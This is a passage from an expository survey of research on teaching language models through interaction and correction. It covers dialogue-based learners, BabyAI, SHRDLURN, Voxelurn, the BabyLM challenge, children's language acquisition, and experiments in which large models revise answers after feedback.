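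The learner's own success caused the problem, because once it was nearly always right, it heard almost nothing but "yes" and began to predict the same reply from the teacher whatever the question. Li and colleagues fixed this either by training equally on each kind of reply, which kept accuracy at 97 per cent or above, or by making the learner guess at random half the time. A teacher who talks to a good student can do neither, unless the student deliberately gives wrong answers.

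In 2016, the laboratory's human teachers were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They wrote questions about films, and the researchers trained a network on 1,000 of these with the correct answers. It then answered 33.3 per cent of new questions correctly. Next, the network answered 10,000 more questions, and workers commented on its answers in their own words. When asked who wrote *Coraline*, it answered "fantasy", and the worker explained that this was a genre and suggested Henry Selick or Neil Gaiman. The laboratory later released chatbots that learned from the public.

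Training on these comments raised accuracy to 43.1 per cent, or 44.1 per cent when correct answers also earned a reward. A network trained on 5,000 questions with correct answers reached 42.9 per cent, and one trained on 10,000 reached 47.6. The 10,000 comments thus improved accuracy about as much as adding 4,000 labelled answers to the first 1,000. The workers could see the correct answer while they wrote, and copying it out would have trained the network better. In normal use, though, people comment anyway, so nobody has to pay for labels.

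The workers could see the answers, so the experiment tests how well a network can use comments from an informed teacher. It provides little evidence about mistaken teachers. Li and colleagues also replaced the workers' comments with scripted ones. When every correct answer was rewarded, accuracy was 40.8 per cent with scripted ratings and 49.4 per cent with scripted corrections. Accuracy with the human comments fell between the two. Another 10,000 scripted comments, half of them ratings and half corrections, raised accuracy only from 47.8 to about 50 per cent.

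### When the learner asks

In the experiments so far, the teacher decided what to say. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, let the learner ask questions before it answered. They built nine simulated tasks in which the teacher's question was misspelled, the learner had trouble finding the relevant fact, or the fact was missing. A learner that could ask what a misspelled question meant, and get a corrected version, answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly, against 75.4 per cent for a learner that never asked. When the film that was the answer was missing from the learner's facts, asking raised accuracy from under 1 per cent to 88.5 per cent. The teacher had told the learner the answer, but the learner had to find it again after ten unrelated sentences.

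Learners could also become dependent on help. A learner that always asked about misspelled questions during training but could not ask during the test scored 64 per cent, worse than the one that had never asked.

Asking questions also takes up the teacher's time, so Li and colleagues deducted points for it. The learner earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer, and lost c points for each question it asked. A learner that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it should ask only if the reply raises its chance of being right by more than c/2. With the accuracies above, help with spelling adds up to 0.27 points to the average score and help with a missing film adds about 1.75, before the deduction for asking. In the simulations, learners that knew little kept asking at values of c where better-informed ones had stopped.

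The researchers also collected about 10,000 training dialogues from Mechanical Turk workers for each of two tasks. When the learner could check whether a fact was relevant, accuracy rose from 71.2 to 77.4 per cent. When it lacked the fact and could ask for the answer, accuracy rose from 30.8 to 79.7 per cent.

The researchers also used these dialogues to measure how well the simulated teacher could replace a human one. They trained learners on either the 10,000 human dialogues or more than 100,000 simulated ones, then tested them on human dialogues. Learners trained on simulated dialogues scored 71.4 per cent on the first task and 78.8 per cent on the second, slightly below those trained on human dialogues. Learners trained on a mixture did best, scoring 79.2 and 82.5 per cent. The researchers reported only the best of ten runs, so the difference between human and simulated dialogues on the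 second task, which was under one point, may be chance.

### How many demonstrations a simple instruction takes

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) measured how many lessons a network needs to learn from scratch to follow instructions. The learner moves around a grid of small rooms and can see only the squares in front of it. It receives instructions in simplified English, such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left". The vocabulary is tiny, but the grammar allows 2.48 × 10^19 instructions. The teacher is a program written to demonstrate any of these tasks. The researchers counted a task as learned when the network succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

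| Task | Demonstrations needed | Attempts needed with rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball; all other objects are grey boxes | 8,400–12,400 | 16,000–17,000 |
| Go to the red ball among objects of all kinds | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Go to any named object in the room | 149,000–193,000 | 0.9–1.1 million |
| Put one object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.2–2.7 million |
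| Go to a named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341,000–409,000 | 0.8–2.0 million |

If each demonstration took a person ten seconds, teaching the network to go to any named object in a single room would take ten to thirteen working weeks. On the hardest level, which combines every skill, the network succeeded only 77 per cent of the time after a million demonstrations.

Interactive teaching reduced the number of demonstrations the network needed. The researchers trained it on 1,024 demonstrations, then repeatedly added demonstrations of tasks it had just failed and trained it again. The easiest task now took fewer than 2,000 demonstrations, the second 32,000 to 36,000, and the third 93,000 to 107,000. The savings ranged from a factor of about five on the easiest task to less than two on the third. These were much smaller than the drop from 300 examples to seven in the price example, where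 the learner already knew what form the answer would take.

A less expert demonstrator sometimes taught better. The researchers also trained a network by trial and error and used its solutions as lessons. A new network needed 1,500 to 2,100 of these to learn the easiest task, compared with at least 8,400 from the scripted teacher, probably because the two networks had the same design and the same solutions were easy for both. A human teacher's way of doing a task may similarly be hard for a network to copy.

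The order of lessons also affected how many demonstrations a network needed. A network that had first learned to go to named objects in one room needed about half as many demonstrations to do so in the maze as a network with no earlier training. One that had first practised finding the only object in a maze needed more than the network with no earlier training.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that teaching by a real person would require an improvement of "at least three orders of magnitude", which would reduce the ten to thirteen weeks to about half an hour. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made three small changes to the network. These raised success on the hardest level to 90.4 per cent and made learning from rewards up to three times as efficient, which was useful progress but far less than the thousandfold improvement required.

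### One player teaches one program

People had already taught a program with far fewer lessons in a game called SHRDLURN. In *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) paid 100 Mechanical Turk workers three dollars each to play it. The player sees stacks of coloured blocks and a goal arrangement hidden from the program, and types an instruction in any language. The program lists the possible results, most probable first. The player scrolls to the one she meant and selects it, which moves the blocks and teaches the program.

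The program starts with no vocabulary, but it has a small formal language of actions that add or remove blocks on stacks chosen by colour or position. A parser turns the player's words into one of these actions, and each selection updates the parser.

In a simplified example, there are only four possible actions: removing the red, cyan, brown or orange blocks. The player types "remove red". The parser has no information yet, so it assigns each action a probability of 25 per cent. She scrolls to the picture without the red blocks and selects it.

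The parser keeps a weight for each pairing of a word with part of an action. After the selection, each weight changes by the difference between what the player chose and what the parser expected. The pairing of the word "red" with the colour red goes up by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and so does the pairing of the word "remove" with the colour red. The pairings of these two words with the other three colours go down by 0.25. The pairing of "remove" with the act of removing doesn't change, because all four actions were removals. (The real program also had weights for combinations of words and set the size of each change separately.)

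An action's probability is proportional to e raised to the sum of its weights. If the player types "remove red" again, removing red has a total of 1.5 and each alternative has −0.5, so

P(remove the red blocks) = e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + 3e^−0.5) = 0.71.

One lesson has raised the probability from 25 to 71 per cent, but the parser has also learned to associate "remove" with red. If the player now types "remove cyan", the parser assigns a probability of 48 per cent to removing red and only 17 per cent to removing cyan.

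A person would reason that the player already has a phrase for removing red and would have used it again. Children reason similarly when they take an unfamiliar word to refer to an object they have no name for. Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into the program. For removing red, "remove cyan" scores 0.48 and "remove red" 0.71, so "remove cyan" gets 40 per cent of the total. For removing cyan, the scores are 0.17 and 0.10, and "remove cyan" gets 64 per cent. Rescaling these shares so that the four actions add up to 100 per cent gives removing red 17 per cent and each of the other actions 28. The program still can't tell cyan from brown or orange, but it now ranks red last. When the player selects the right picture, the word "cyan" gets its first weight.

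The players accepted an average of 89 results each in about an hour. For the ten best players, the program's first guess was right 52.8 per cent of the time, including the start of the game, before it had learned anything. That fell to 48.6 per cent without the reasoning about the player's choice of words, and a program that only memorised whole phrases scored 25.4 per cent. Across all 100 players, the full program scored 33.8 per cent. The reasoning assumes that people choose their words carefully, so it did not help with less consistent players and sometimes made the guesses worse.

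Some of the improvement came from the teachers. One player used the word "the" in each of the first 20 instructions and in none of the last 75. Others settled on a single word for an action or dropped unnecessary details. One taught the program Polish, and five invented languages of their own. Players who described the arrangement they wanted, instead of the action, did badly.

Twenty-two players taught the program no real language. They typed things like "how are you" and finished the game mostly by scrolling, because every action they needed was among the first 125 results. Teaching the program meant giving it names for things it could already do, since, as Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues pointed out, it started with a lot of knowledge about its task, above all its formal language.

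### Teaching by definition

Picking a result from a list works only if the list is short. Choosing one of 125 results gives the program at most 7 bits of information. A palm tree in a box of 3 × 3 × 4 cells, with ten possible colours per cell, is one of 10^36 arrangements, so specifying it takes about 120 bits. *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) therefore let people define new phrases using ones the program could already interpret. The system, Voxelurn, started with a simple programming language for building with coloured cubes.

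For example, a user could define "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]". The program found the colour, direction and number in both versions and replaced them with blanks, so it would also understand "add blue left times 5". Users could also build on each other's definitions. One defined "add palm tree" as a brown trunk, a move to the top and some leaves, each of which had its own definition.

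Seventy workers passed a test in the programming language, and 42 of them went on to build whatever they liked. In three days they made 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions, from which the program derived 2,817 new rules. It had started with fewer than 100. All the users taught the same program, and it carried out 36,589 of their instructions. Of the last 10,000, 85.9 per cent used language that users had taught it. Some of this was only shorthand, such as "l" for "select left", but other phrases stood for whole objects, such as a green monster or a dancer.

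Because users shared one program, one user's mistakes could affect the others. In an early version, users could redefine the basic words, and confusion spread once "red" could mean several colours, so the researchers blocked changes to the original language. The program also learned whose definitions other people accepted, and it gave its lowest score to a user who had defined many concepts as single short words. *Neural Abstructions* (2021) applied the approach to Minecraft, where users changed a house by talking to an agent and could define new instructions for it.

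The same idea suits a personal assistant, because its developers cannot foresee everything a user will want. In *Instructable Intelligent Personal Agent* (2016), Azaria, Krishnamurthy and Mitchell built an email assistant that learned new commands as sequences of commands it already knew. After a user had taught it to forward an email to Alice, it could forward one to Bob. In a study, users taught it commands without being told to, and those commands significantly reduced the time they needed for email tasks. In a later version, Labutov, Srivastava and Mitchell let users teach it new concepts and procedures with conditions.

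*Interactive Teaching for Conversational AI* (Ping, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar system that Amazon designed for its assistant, Alexa. The system has three components. The first finds the part of a request that the assistant doesn't understand. If a user says "set an alarm for my baseball practice", the assistant asks when the practice is. The second component extracts the definition from the answer, and the third decides whether to ask again, carry out the request or give up. The system stores successful definitions for later use but doesn't change the main language model, so one user's teaching cannot make the assistant worse for other users.

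Much of the design deals with people not behaving like a scripted teacher. They abandon a request halfway through ("set the lights to, never mind"), ramble, change the subject, or give definitions that make sense to a person but not to the assistant. Ping and colleagues report better accuracy for the separate components, but a count of lessons that worked for customers would be stronger evidence. Amazon announced that customers could teach Alexa directly, according to Amazon Science's *Alexa & Friends features Gokhan Tur, Alexa AI senior principal scientist*.

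### Sixty teachers and a news classifier

Chhibber and Law's experiment compares teaching by conversation with ordinary training on labelled data. Their 60 workers exchanged 31,199 messages with a chatbot, each sending about 200 and receiving about 320. The chatbot asked which words in an article showed that it belonged to a category, which words were irrelevant, and which words outside the article also fitted the category. To classify a new article, it compared the article's words with those it had been taught, using word2vec, a table of word meanings that a small network had learned from Google News text.

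After teaching, the average score was 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same type of classifier scored 0.89 when trained on 120,000 labelled articles. A score of 0.48 is respectable for about 200 messages from one untrained person, and the best teachers' 0.70 is impressive. Workers who exchanged more messages with their chatbot or tested it more often got better results. Words from outside the articles tended to lower the score.

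Chhibber and Law then combined the two methods. Adding the best teacher's lessons to the trained classifier raised its score from 0.890 to 0.901, while adding the worst teacher's lowered it to 0.872. Adding the lessons of all 60 workers together gave 0.884, slightly below the classifier's score without them. Once a model has plenty of data, a teacher has to be better than average to improve it, and the chatbot had no way to identify those teachers.

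### Why the human teachers succeeded in narrow worlds

SHRDLURN and BabyAI both involve moving coloured objects according to short instructions, but SHRDLURN's players accepted about 89 results each, while BabyAI's learner needed tens or hundreds of thousands of demonstrations for most tasks. Part of the difference is that SHRDLURN had a lower standard of success, since its program's first guess was right only about half the time, even for its best players. Most of the difference is probably because SHRDLURN's program started with a complete view of the blocks and a list of possible actions, so the player only had to teach it which words matched them. The BabyAI network had to learn to recognise objects, find its way around and understand words, all at once.

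The other successes with human teachers had similar help. Voxelurn came with a programming language, the email assistant with a set of commands, and the news classifier with four categories and a table of word meanings. Within such limits, a misunderstanding usually leads to one of a few other actions, and the user can see at once that something is wrong. Ordinary conversation has no list of possible meanings to scroll through. A program that misunderstands a question about a friend's illness might give a fluent but irrelevant answer, and the user may not realise what it misunderstood.

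The scripted teachers made the task easier in a different way, because they could interpret and answer every question and did not tire, even after 400,000 demonstrations. They also used the same few phrases throughout, so a learner could succeed without coping with the variety of human language. But the best SHRDLURN players noticed what was difficult for the program and simplified their language, which a script cannot do. Experiments with scripts can therefore overestimate how well a learner will do with people in some respects and underestimate it in others.

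### How pretrained models overtook this work

Pretraining removed most of the difficulties these researchers were working on. A large language model has been trained on huge numbers of sentences about colours, rooms and films. It can recognise that "discard" and "remove" sometimes mean the same thing, that cyan is a colour, and that "sttar" is probably a misspelling of "star". From the start, it can also use corrections given in words.

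Amazon's system already reflected this change. It used BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text, to find unfamiliar phrases and interpret definitions. *ANPL* (2023), written after the change, describes the limits of Voxelurn. Voxelurn's users had to work within its predefined language, whereas ANPL's users could describe programs in unrestricted English and get code in Python, a general-purpose programming language. *Playpen* (2025) is still inspired by the idea that people learn language through social interaction, but it uses conversational games to post-train models that can already talk.

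These results give the strong claim little support, because whenever people taught a program successfully in an hour or so, someone had already built in the possible actions or categories. They don't disprove it, since the experiments used small networks and simple learning methods, and a better learner might need far fewer lessons. The results are more encouraging for the weak claim. An assistant can't learn from pretraining, however extensive, when a particular user has baseball practice, but it can find out by asking one question.

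## Evidence from children and from models trained on a child's amount of language

The networks in these early experiments may simply have been poor learners. Children are much better at learning to talk. They learn largely through conversation, and from far less language than a large model needs, so people usually cite them as proof that a teacher could replace pretraining. Turing had the same comparison in mind when he proposed educating a child machine. Whether the example applies to machines depends on how much of a child's success comes from teaching.

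### How many words a child hears

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child hears at most roughly a million words a month. Children who grow up with little speech around them may hear about 100,000. At 150 words a minute, a million words a month is 3.7 hours of talk a day, and 100,000 is 22 minutes.

Frank compared the totals with the training data of two language models, GPT-3 (2020) and Chinchilla (2022), and found that the models' data was 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Developers have since trained models on even more data. The table compares Frank's estimates with the roughly 25 trillion words that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

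| Person | Words heard or read so far | DeepSeek's training text is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 4 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 400,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears little speech and doesn't read | 30 million | 800,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who hears a lot and reads two or three books a week | 400 million | 60,000 |

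The full-time teacher who would need 940,000 years to speak DeepSeek's training data could therefore say, in a little over two years, as much as any five-year-old has heard. If a machine could learn as a child does, the strong claim would be practical.

However, these word counts don't measure how much teaching a child receives. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, which includes speech the child merely overhears. They also note that the amount of speech addressed to children varies by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups. Children in all these groups learn to talk, so they can evidently learn with very different amounts of teaching.

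### Whether parents correct grammar

Gold's theorem made it important to know whether adults tell children which sentences are ungrammatical. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for such corrections in transcripts of three American children talking with their parents. They found that the parents responded to whether a sentence was true and paid little attention to its grammar. When Eve said "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", her mother told her that was right. Another child said in a grammatical sentence that Walt Disney was on TV on Tuesday, and was corrected because the programme was on a different day. A learner that took these replies as ratings of its grammar would have drawn the wrong conclusion both times.

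In a 2003 study, Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark examined five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. The adults often rephrased a child's mistake in the correct form, as a parent might answer "I goed there" with "Oh, you went there?" They did this significantly more often than they repeated sentences that were already correct, and they did it for errors of pronunciation, word endings, vocabulary and syntax. The children seemed to notice, since they repeated the corrected part or objected when the adult had misunderstood them.

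The two findings are compatible, since Brown and Hanlon counted approval and Chouinard and Clark counted rephrasings. Researchers disagree about whether children need the rephrasings. Adults let many errors pass and also repeat correct sentences, so a child can't treat every repetition as a "no". Gary Marcus calculated in 1993 that, with feedback this noisy, a child would have to say the same wrong sentence at least 85 times to be reasonably sure it was wrong. Chouinard and Clark's account partly avoids this problem. If the child recognises that the adult means the same thing, the difference in wording shows where the error is, and one rephrasing can be enough.

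*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites later research in which corrections had both immediate and delayed effects on children's speech. This shows that corrections can help, but not that children need them to learn grammar. It would be unethical to test that by raising a child without corrections.

### What children have besides words

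Interaction with other people is only one of three possible reasons Frank gives for children's efficiency. Another is inherited structure. Some researchers think infants are born with a basic understanding of objects, agents and events. Noam Chomsky argued that they must also inherit constraints on grammar, because what a child hears is consistent with infinitely many grammars, but children reliably arrive at the right one. If either view is correct, some of what children know comes from evolution, and counting the words they hear leaves that out. The child would then resemble the program in SHRDLURN, which started with a list of possible actions.

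Children also see, touch and handle the things that people talk about. A two-year-old who hears "dog" while a dog licks her hand gets far more from the word than a model that processes it in a sentence. But blind children learn to talk too, so no single sense can be essential.

Some word learning may need no teacher at all. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that a network trained on audio recordings from a thousand days of infants' surroundings built up its vocabulary at the same pace as real children, even though recordings can't respond to a learner's mistakes.

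The third reason is interaction, which includes correction, adults simplifying their speech for children, and children taking part in the conversation. Salhan and colleagues describe evidence that children prefer material that is neither too easy nor too hard for them, which is a simple form of active learning. Frank thinks training on human feedback probably explains why products like ChatGPT respond appropriately in conversation, which fits the weak claim better than the strong one.

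Children's success does not show which of these advantages a neural network lacks. Researchers can investigate this by training a network on as much language as a child gets and then adding a teacher.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. The organisers estimated that a child hears 24 to 84 million words in twelve years, at 2 to 7 million a year, and rounded up to a limit of 100 million. A second limit of 10 million corresponds to the first two to five years of life. Over half of the original training text was transcribed or scripted speech, much of it film subtitles. Only 5 per cent was speech addressed to children, a share that later rose to 29 per cent.

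The main test of grammar, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

Models did surprisingly well on such tests without any teacher. On the competition's evaluations, the best entries in 2023 beat Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries in 2025 came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP. Most of this progress came from better network designs and training methods. Much of the data used in pretraining therefore seems unnecessary for learning basic grammar.

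These models do worse at conversation. When Salhan and colleagues asked one what it liked to do in summer, it repeated the question, then said that winter was about to begin and that the months were "hotter and colder". Charpentier and colleagues also found that models of this kind had too little training data to develop reliable in-context learning, and they cite earlier research in which the necessary mechanism appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This is a serious problem for the strong claim, because after a child's amount of text a model still can't reliably use a spoken correction in its next answer, so every lesson has to be trained into its weights.

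It is unclear how closely the models' situation resembles a child's. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, object that a model may read its 100 million words ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The organisers reply that people also revisit what they have heard in memory. A recent result partly supports this. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, a network that received two years of a child's input learned no words until it could return to earlier material. Bazin and colleagues add that researchers disagree about which texts resemble a child's experience, and that models trained on the more realistic collections generally remain below human level on syntax. These objections matter more for theories of how children learn than for determining how little data a machine needs.

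Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, restricted what their models read about rather than how much they read. They trained the models only on material from the American elementary-school curriculum, but used 88 billion tokens of it, several hundred times the language a child gets by that age, even in a talkative household. Further training and examples in the conversation made the models better at what the curriculum covered, but did not meaningfully improve their performance beyond it. If that holds for human lessons too, teaching after pretraining can't easily make up for knowledge that pretraining left out.

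### A competition with teachers

In 2025 the organisers added a track called INTERACTION, in which a second model could act as the teacher. The student could receive at most 100 million words, including everything the teacher wrote, and could produce at most 100 million of its own. The teacher had to be one of a few small Llama models or any language model with fewer than a billion weights. It could rewrite the student's sentences, comment on them or score them, but participants could not give the student the teacher's weights, internal calculations or probabilities. Otherwise the student could have copied the teacher's probability for every possible next word, which is far more information than a conversation provides.

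In the example the organisers supplied, the student was an untrained GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, and the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B. The student was given the first half of a passage and wrote the rest, which the teacher then revised for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student first learned to predict the revised passage, then trained to prefer the teacher's version to its own. The process ran for 20 rounds, each with new passages.

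Four participants entered ten models. The winner, BLM, wrote story endings, which a Llama teacher scored for coherence, readability and creativity. The table compares these two students with models that learned from text alone. "Accuracy" combines tests of grammar, knowledge and comprehension, and "human-likeness" measures, for example, whether a model has difficulty with the same words that slow down human readers.

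| Model | Teaching | Accuracy | Human-likeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 | Corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| BLM | Scores | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| BLaLM, a new text-only model | None | 54.4 | 23.6 | 39.0 |
| GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner | None | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

Corrections raised GPT-2's average by about one point. The gain came entirely from higher human-likeness scores, while accuracy fell. Changing the network's design raised the average by seven points. One text-only entry averaged 42.3 with a limit of 10 million words. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction is not yet as effective as ordinary pretraining on human text, though they expect to keep exploring it.

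The organisers dropped INTERACTION as a separate track in 2026 because it had too few entries and none of them outperformed the models in the main text track (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). BLM did have a higher average than the main text track's two prize winners, but not a higher one than BLaLM. Participants may still use a teacher in the text tracks, within the same word limits. With only four participants in one year, the result is better evidence about the methods people have tried than about what a teacher could achieve.

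### Faster word learning

The most favourable result is slightly older. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, gave an untrained GPT-2 a lesson after every three steps of ordinary text prediction. The student received the first five tokens of a sentence and continued it, and a teacher model continued the same five tokens. A reward model then scored both versions:

r = log(n̂ / n)

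Here n is the number of steps the student has trained for, and n̂ is the step at which a model normally starts to produce text of that quality. The student therefore gets a reward at step 500 for text that usually appears at step 5,000, but a penalty for the same text at step 50,000. Similarly, parents celebrate a baby's first words but would worry if a ten-year-old said nothing else.

Ma and colleagues counted a word as learned once the student's difficulty in predicting it had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level. Learning common words took about 870 steps with text alone and 130 with the full method. It took about 400 steps with the teacher's demonstrations but not the student's own attempts, and nearly 800 with attempts but no demonstrations, so practice alone helped little.

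The advantage was temporary. By the end of training, after 10,000 steps, students with and without a teacher had vocabularies of the same size and did about equally well on comprehension tests. The advantage was also limited to words the teacher used. When the researchers stopped the teacher from using 40 particular words, the student learned those words no sooner than it would have from text alone.

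### Better grammar, but not better conversation

Salhan and colleagues used a system called ContingentChat to try to make a model already trained on 100 million words better at conversation. The model continued the beginning of a telephone conversation, Llama 3.1 8B generated an improved reply, and the model was trained to prefer that reply to its own. After five rounds, its score on the BLiMP grammar test had risen from 70.5 to 75.7 per cent, and its score on a supplementary grammar test from 55.2 to 67.7. But on a test of past tenses for invented verbs, the correlation between its choices and people's fell from 0.25 to 0.04. Some of the improvement may have come from training on more text rather than from comparing the improved replies with its own.

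The researchers then judged ten conversations between teacher and student. Most were grammatical and superficially cohesive, but they failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. The student had improved at grammar, although the lessons were meant to improve its conversation.

A second experiment used a teacher whose language became harder from round to round. The order of the lessons, which human teachers plan carefully, made almost no difference here. The student finished with 75.2 per cent on BLiMP when the lessons ran from easy to hard, and 75.3 per cent when they ran from hard to easy. Almost all the improvement came in the first round.

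Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, found the opposite pattern when they trained a model only on conversation, using 10 million words of exchanges between children and adults. They then tested whether it could tell a child's real reply from a random one of the same length, and tried several kinds of further training.

| Model | Grammar (BLiMP), % | Picking the real reply, % |
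|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with Llama's corrections, from the competition | 72.2 | 58.1 |
| Trained only on dialogue | 56.1 | 64.3 |
| The same, then trained to prefer real children's replies | 55.6 | 68.4 |
| The same, then trained to prefer replies written by Llama | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| The same, then rewarded by four automatic measures | 55.1–56.4 | 60.6–63.7 |

The model trained only on dialogue was better at recognising a suitable reply but scored barely above chance on grammar. Part of that weakness is due to its smaller training set, a tenth the size of the competition model's. On a grammar test limited to words that occur in conversations with children, it scored 65.5 per cent, against 77.7 per cent for the competition model.

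The further training improved only the skill it practised, and the gain was clear only when the replies came from real children. Llama's imitations of a child were more grammatical and more varied, but the model learned little from them about how children answer. Training on automatic rewards, which included Llama's confidence in a reply and another model's score for it, made the model slightly worse at picking the real reply. Experiments with simulated teachers may therefore underestimate how much human partners could improve this skill.

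One kind of feedback resembles the kind at issue in the dispute about parents. When a child's sentence is unclear, adults often ask what the child means. In *BabyLM Turns 3*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) describe a reward based on this habit. A program learns from real conversations which sentences prompt such a question, and the student model gets a point for each sentence that the program predicts would not prompt one. Padovani and colleagues report that when Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi tried this, their model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences, but the training had mixed or no effects on its scores on standard grammar tests. A model can avoid such questions by avoiding difficult sentences, without learning to form them correctly.

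### What the teachers had read

None of these students had a human teacher. Ma and colleagues considered it impractical to recruit people to supervise a model through thousands of rounds, and most of the later studies used Llama as the teacher. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times the number of words the student was allowed. The competition's limit covered the text the teacher produced but not its training data, so a massive data set still influenced the teaching. Even in Ma's study, where another small GPT-2 gave the demonstrations, the reward model was a version of Llama 2.

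A human teacher would have experienced only a few hundred million words, but would have to do the teacher's share of the work. In the organisers' example, Llama rewrote the second half of every passage, roughly 50 million words in all. A person typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about ten years to do the same. GPT-2 trained without a teacher averaged only about one point lower than the taught model.

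## Experiments on large models that are corrected during a conversation

Unlike a network trained on only as much text as a child encounters, a large pretrained model can use a correction in its next answer, but it doesn't always do so. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who told two leading models to "be concise" after each had written a long explanation. One model summarised its explanation in a few sentences. The other replied that it would keep its responses short, but did not shorten the explanation.

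This ability is hard to measure, because a model that gets a second attempt may succeed without using the teacher's comment at all.

### Corrections compared with simply trying again

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in thirteen open models (models whose weights anyone can download) from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba. The smallest had about 1 billion weights and the largest 120 billion. Each model taught all thirteen, including itself, which made 169 pairs of student and teacher.

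The problems were olympiad mathematics from Omni-MATH, programming contest problems from Codeforces, puzzles about languages from Linguini, and puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 in which coloured grids change according to a rule the student has to work out from a few examples. The student attempted a problem and a program checked the answer. If it was wrong, the teacher pointed out the most important mistake without giving the final answer, and the student tried again, for up to ten attempts. The teachers did not have the correct answers, though on Codeforces they saw how the student's program had done on its tests. In the control, the student received only a request to revise its solution.

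The table shows the percentage of problems that the students solved within ten attempts, averaged over the students.

| Task set | Trying again | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Codeforces | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Linguini | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

On Omni-MATH, the students solved 23 to 24 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. More than half of their improvement with the best teacher would therefore have happened without one. Even the control gave the students some information, because they had to try again only when their last answer was wrong, which amounts to being told "no" without an explanation.

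The last column makes the teachers look better than a user could expect, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the final scores. Averaged over all thirteen teachers, the score on Omni-MATH was 52.1 per cent, about eight points above the control. The ARC-AGI-1 results are also hard to interpret. One student, Gemma 4 31B, solved about 11 per cent of these puzzles at its first attempt in the control and 53 per cent in the runs with a teacher. No teacher had commented by then, so something other than feedback must have differed between the runs.

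The first comment produced between 31 and 58 per cent of the total improvement, depending on the task set, and the first four produced between 71 and 87 per cent. A human teacher who stopped after four comments would therefore lose fairly little of the improvement.

### Good students and good teachers

The size of the improvement depended mainly on the student. The student model accounted for roughly 80 to 96 per cent of the variation between pairs, and the teacher model for 1 to 13 per cent. This gap is partly due to which students were tested, since the smallest ones failed most problems whoever taught them. For any one student, results with the best and worst teachers still differed by 9 to 16 points on average.

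Solving problems and using feedback turned out to be different abilities. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68 per cent of the problems at the first attempt and Gemma 4 31B solved 58 per cent. After ten attempts with feedback, Gemma had reached 91 per cent and GPT-OSS about 81 per cent. Teaching was also a separate ability, since in about a third of the comparisons between two teachers, the one that solved fewer problems itself got better results from its student.

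In one of the recorded dialogues, the teacher's comment stated nearly the whole rule, though it didn't give away the finished grid. The student had to arrange four copies of a shape in a cross, and it had flipped some of them. The teacher told it to rotate the copies instead and gave the number of degrees for each arm of the cross. The student solved the puzzle at its next attempt.

A teacher can be this specific only if it knows what the answer should look like. In a further test with the four Gemma models, Cupiał and colleagues gave the teachers the correct answers. On Linguini, where the teachers could not solve most of the puzzles themselves, the students' score rose from 19.5 to 46.3 per cent. On ARC-AGI-1 it rose only from 36.2 to 40.8 per cent.

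### When a model ignores a correct hint

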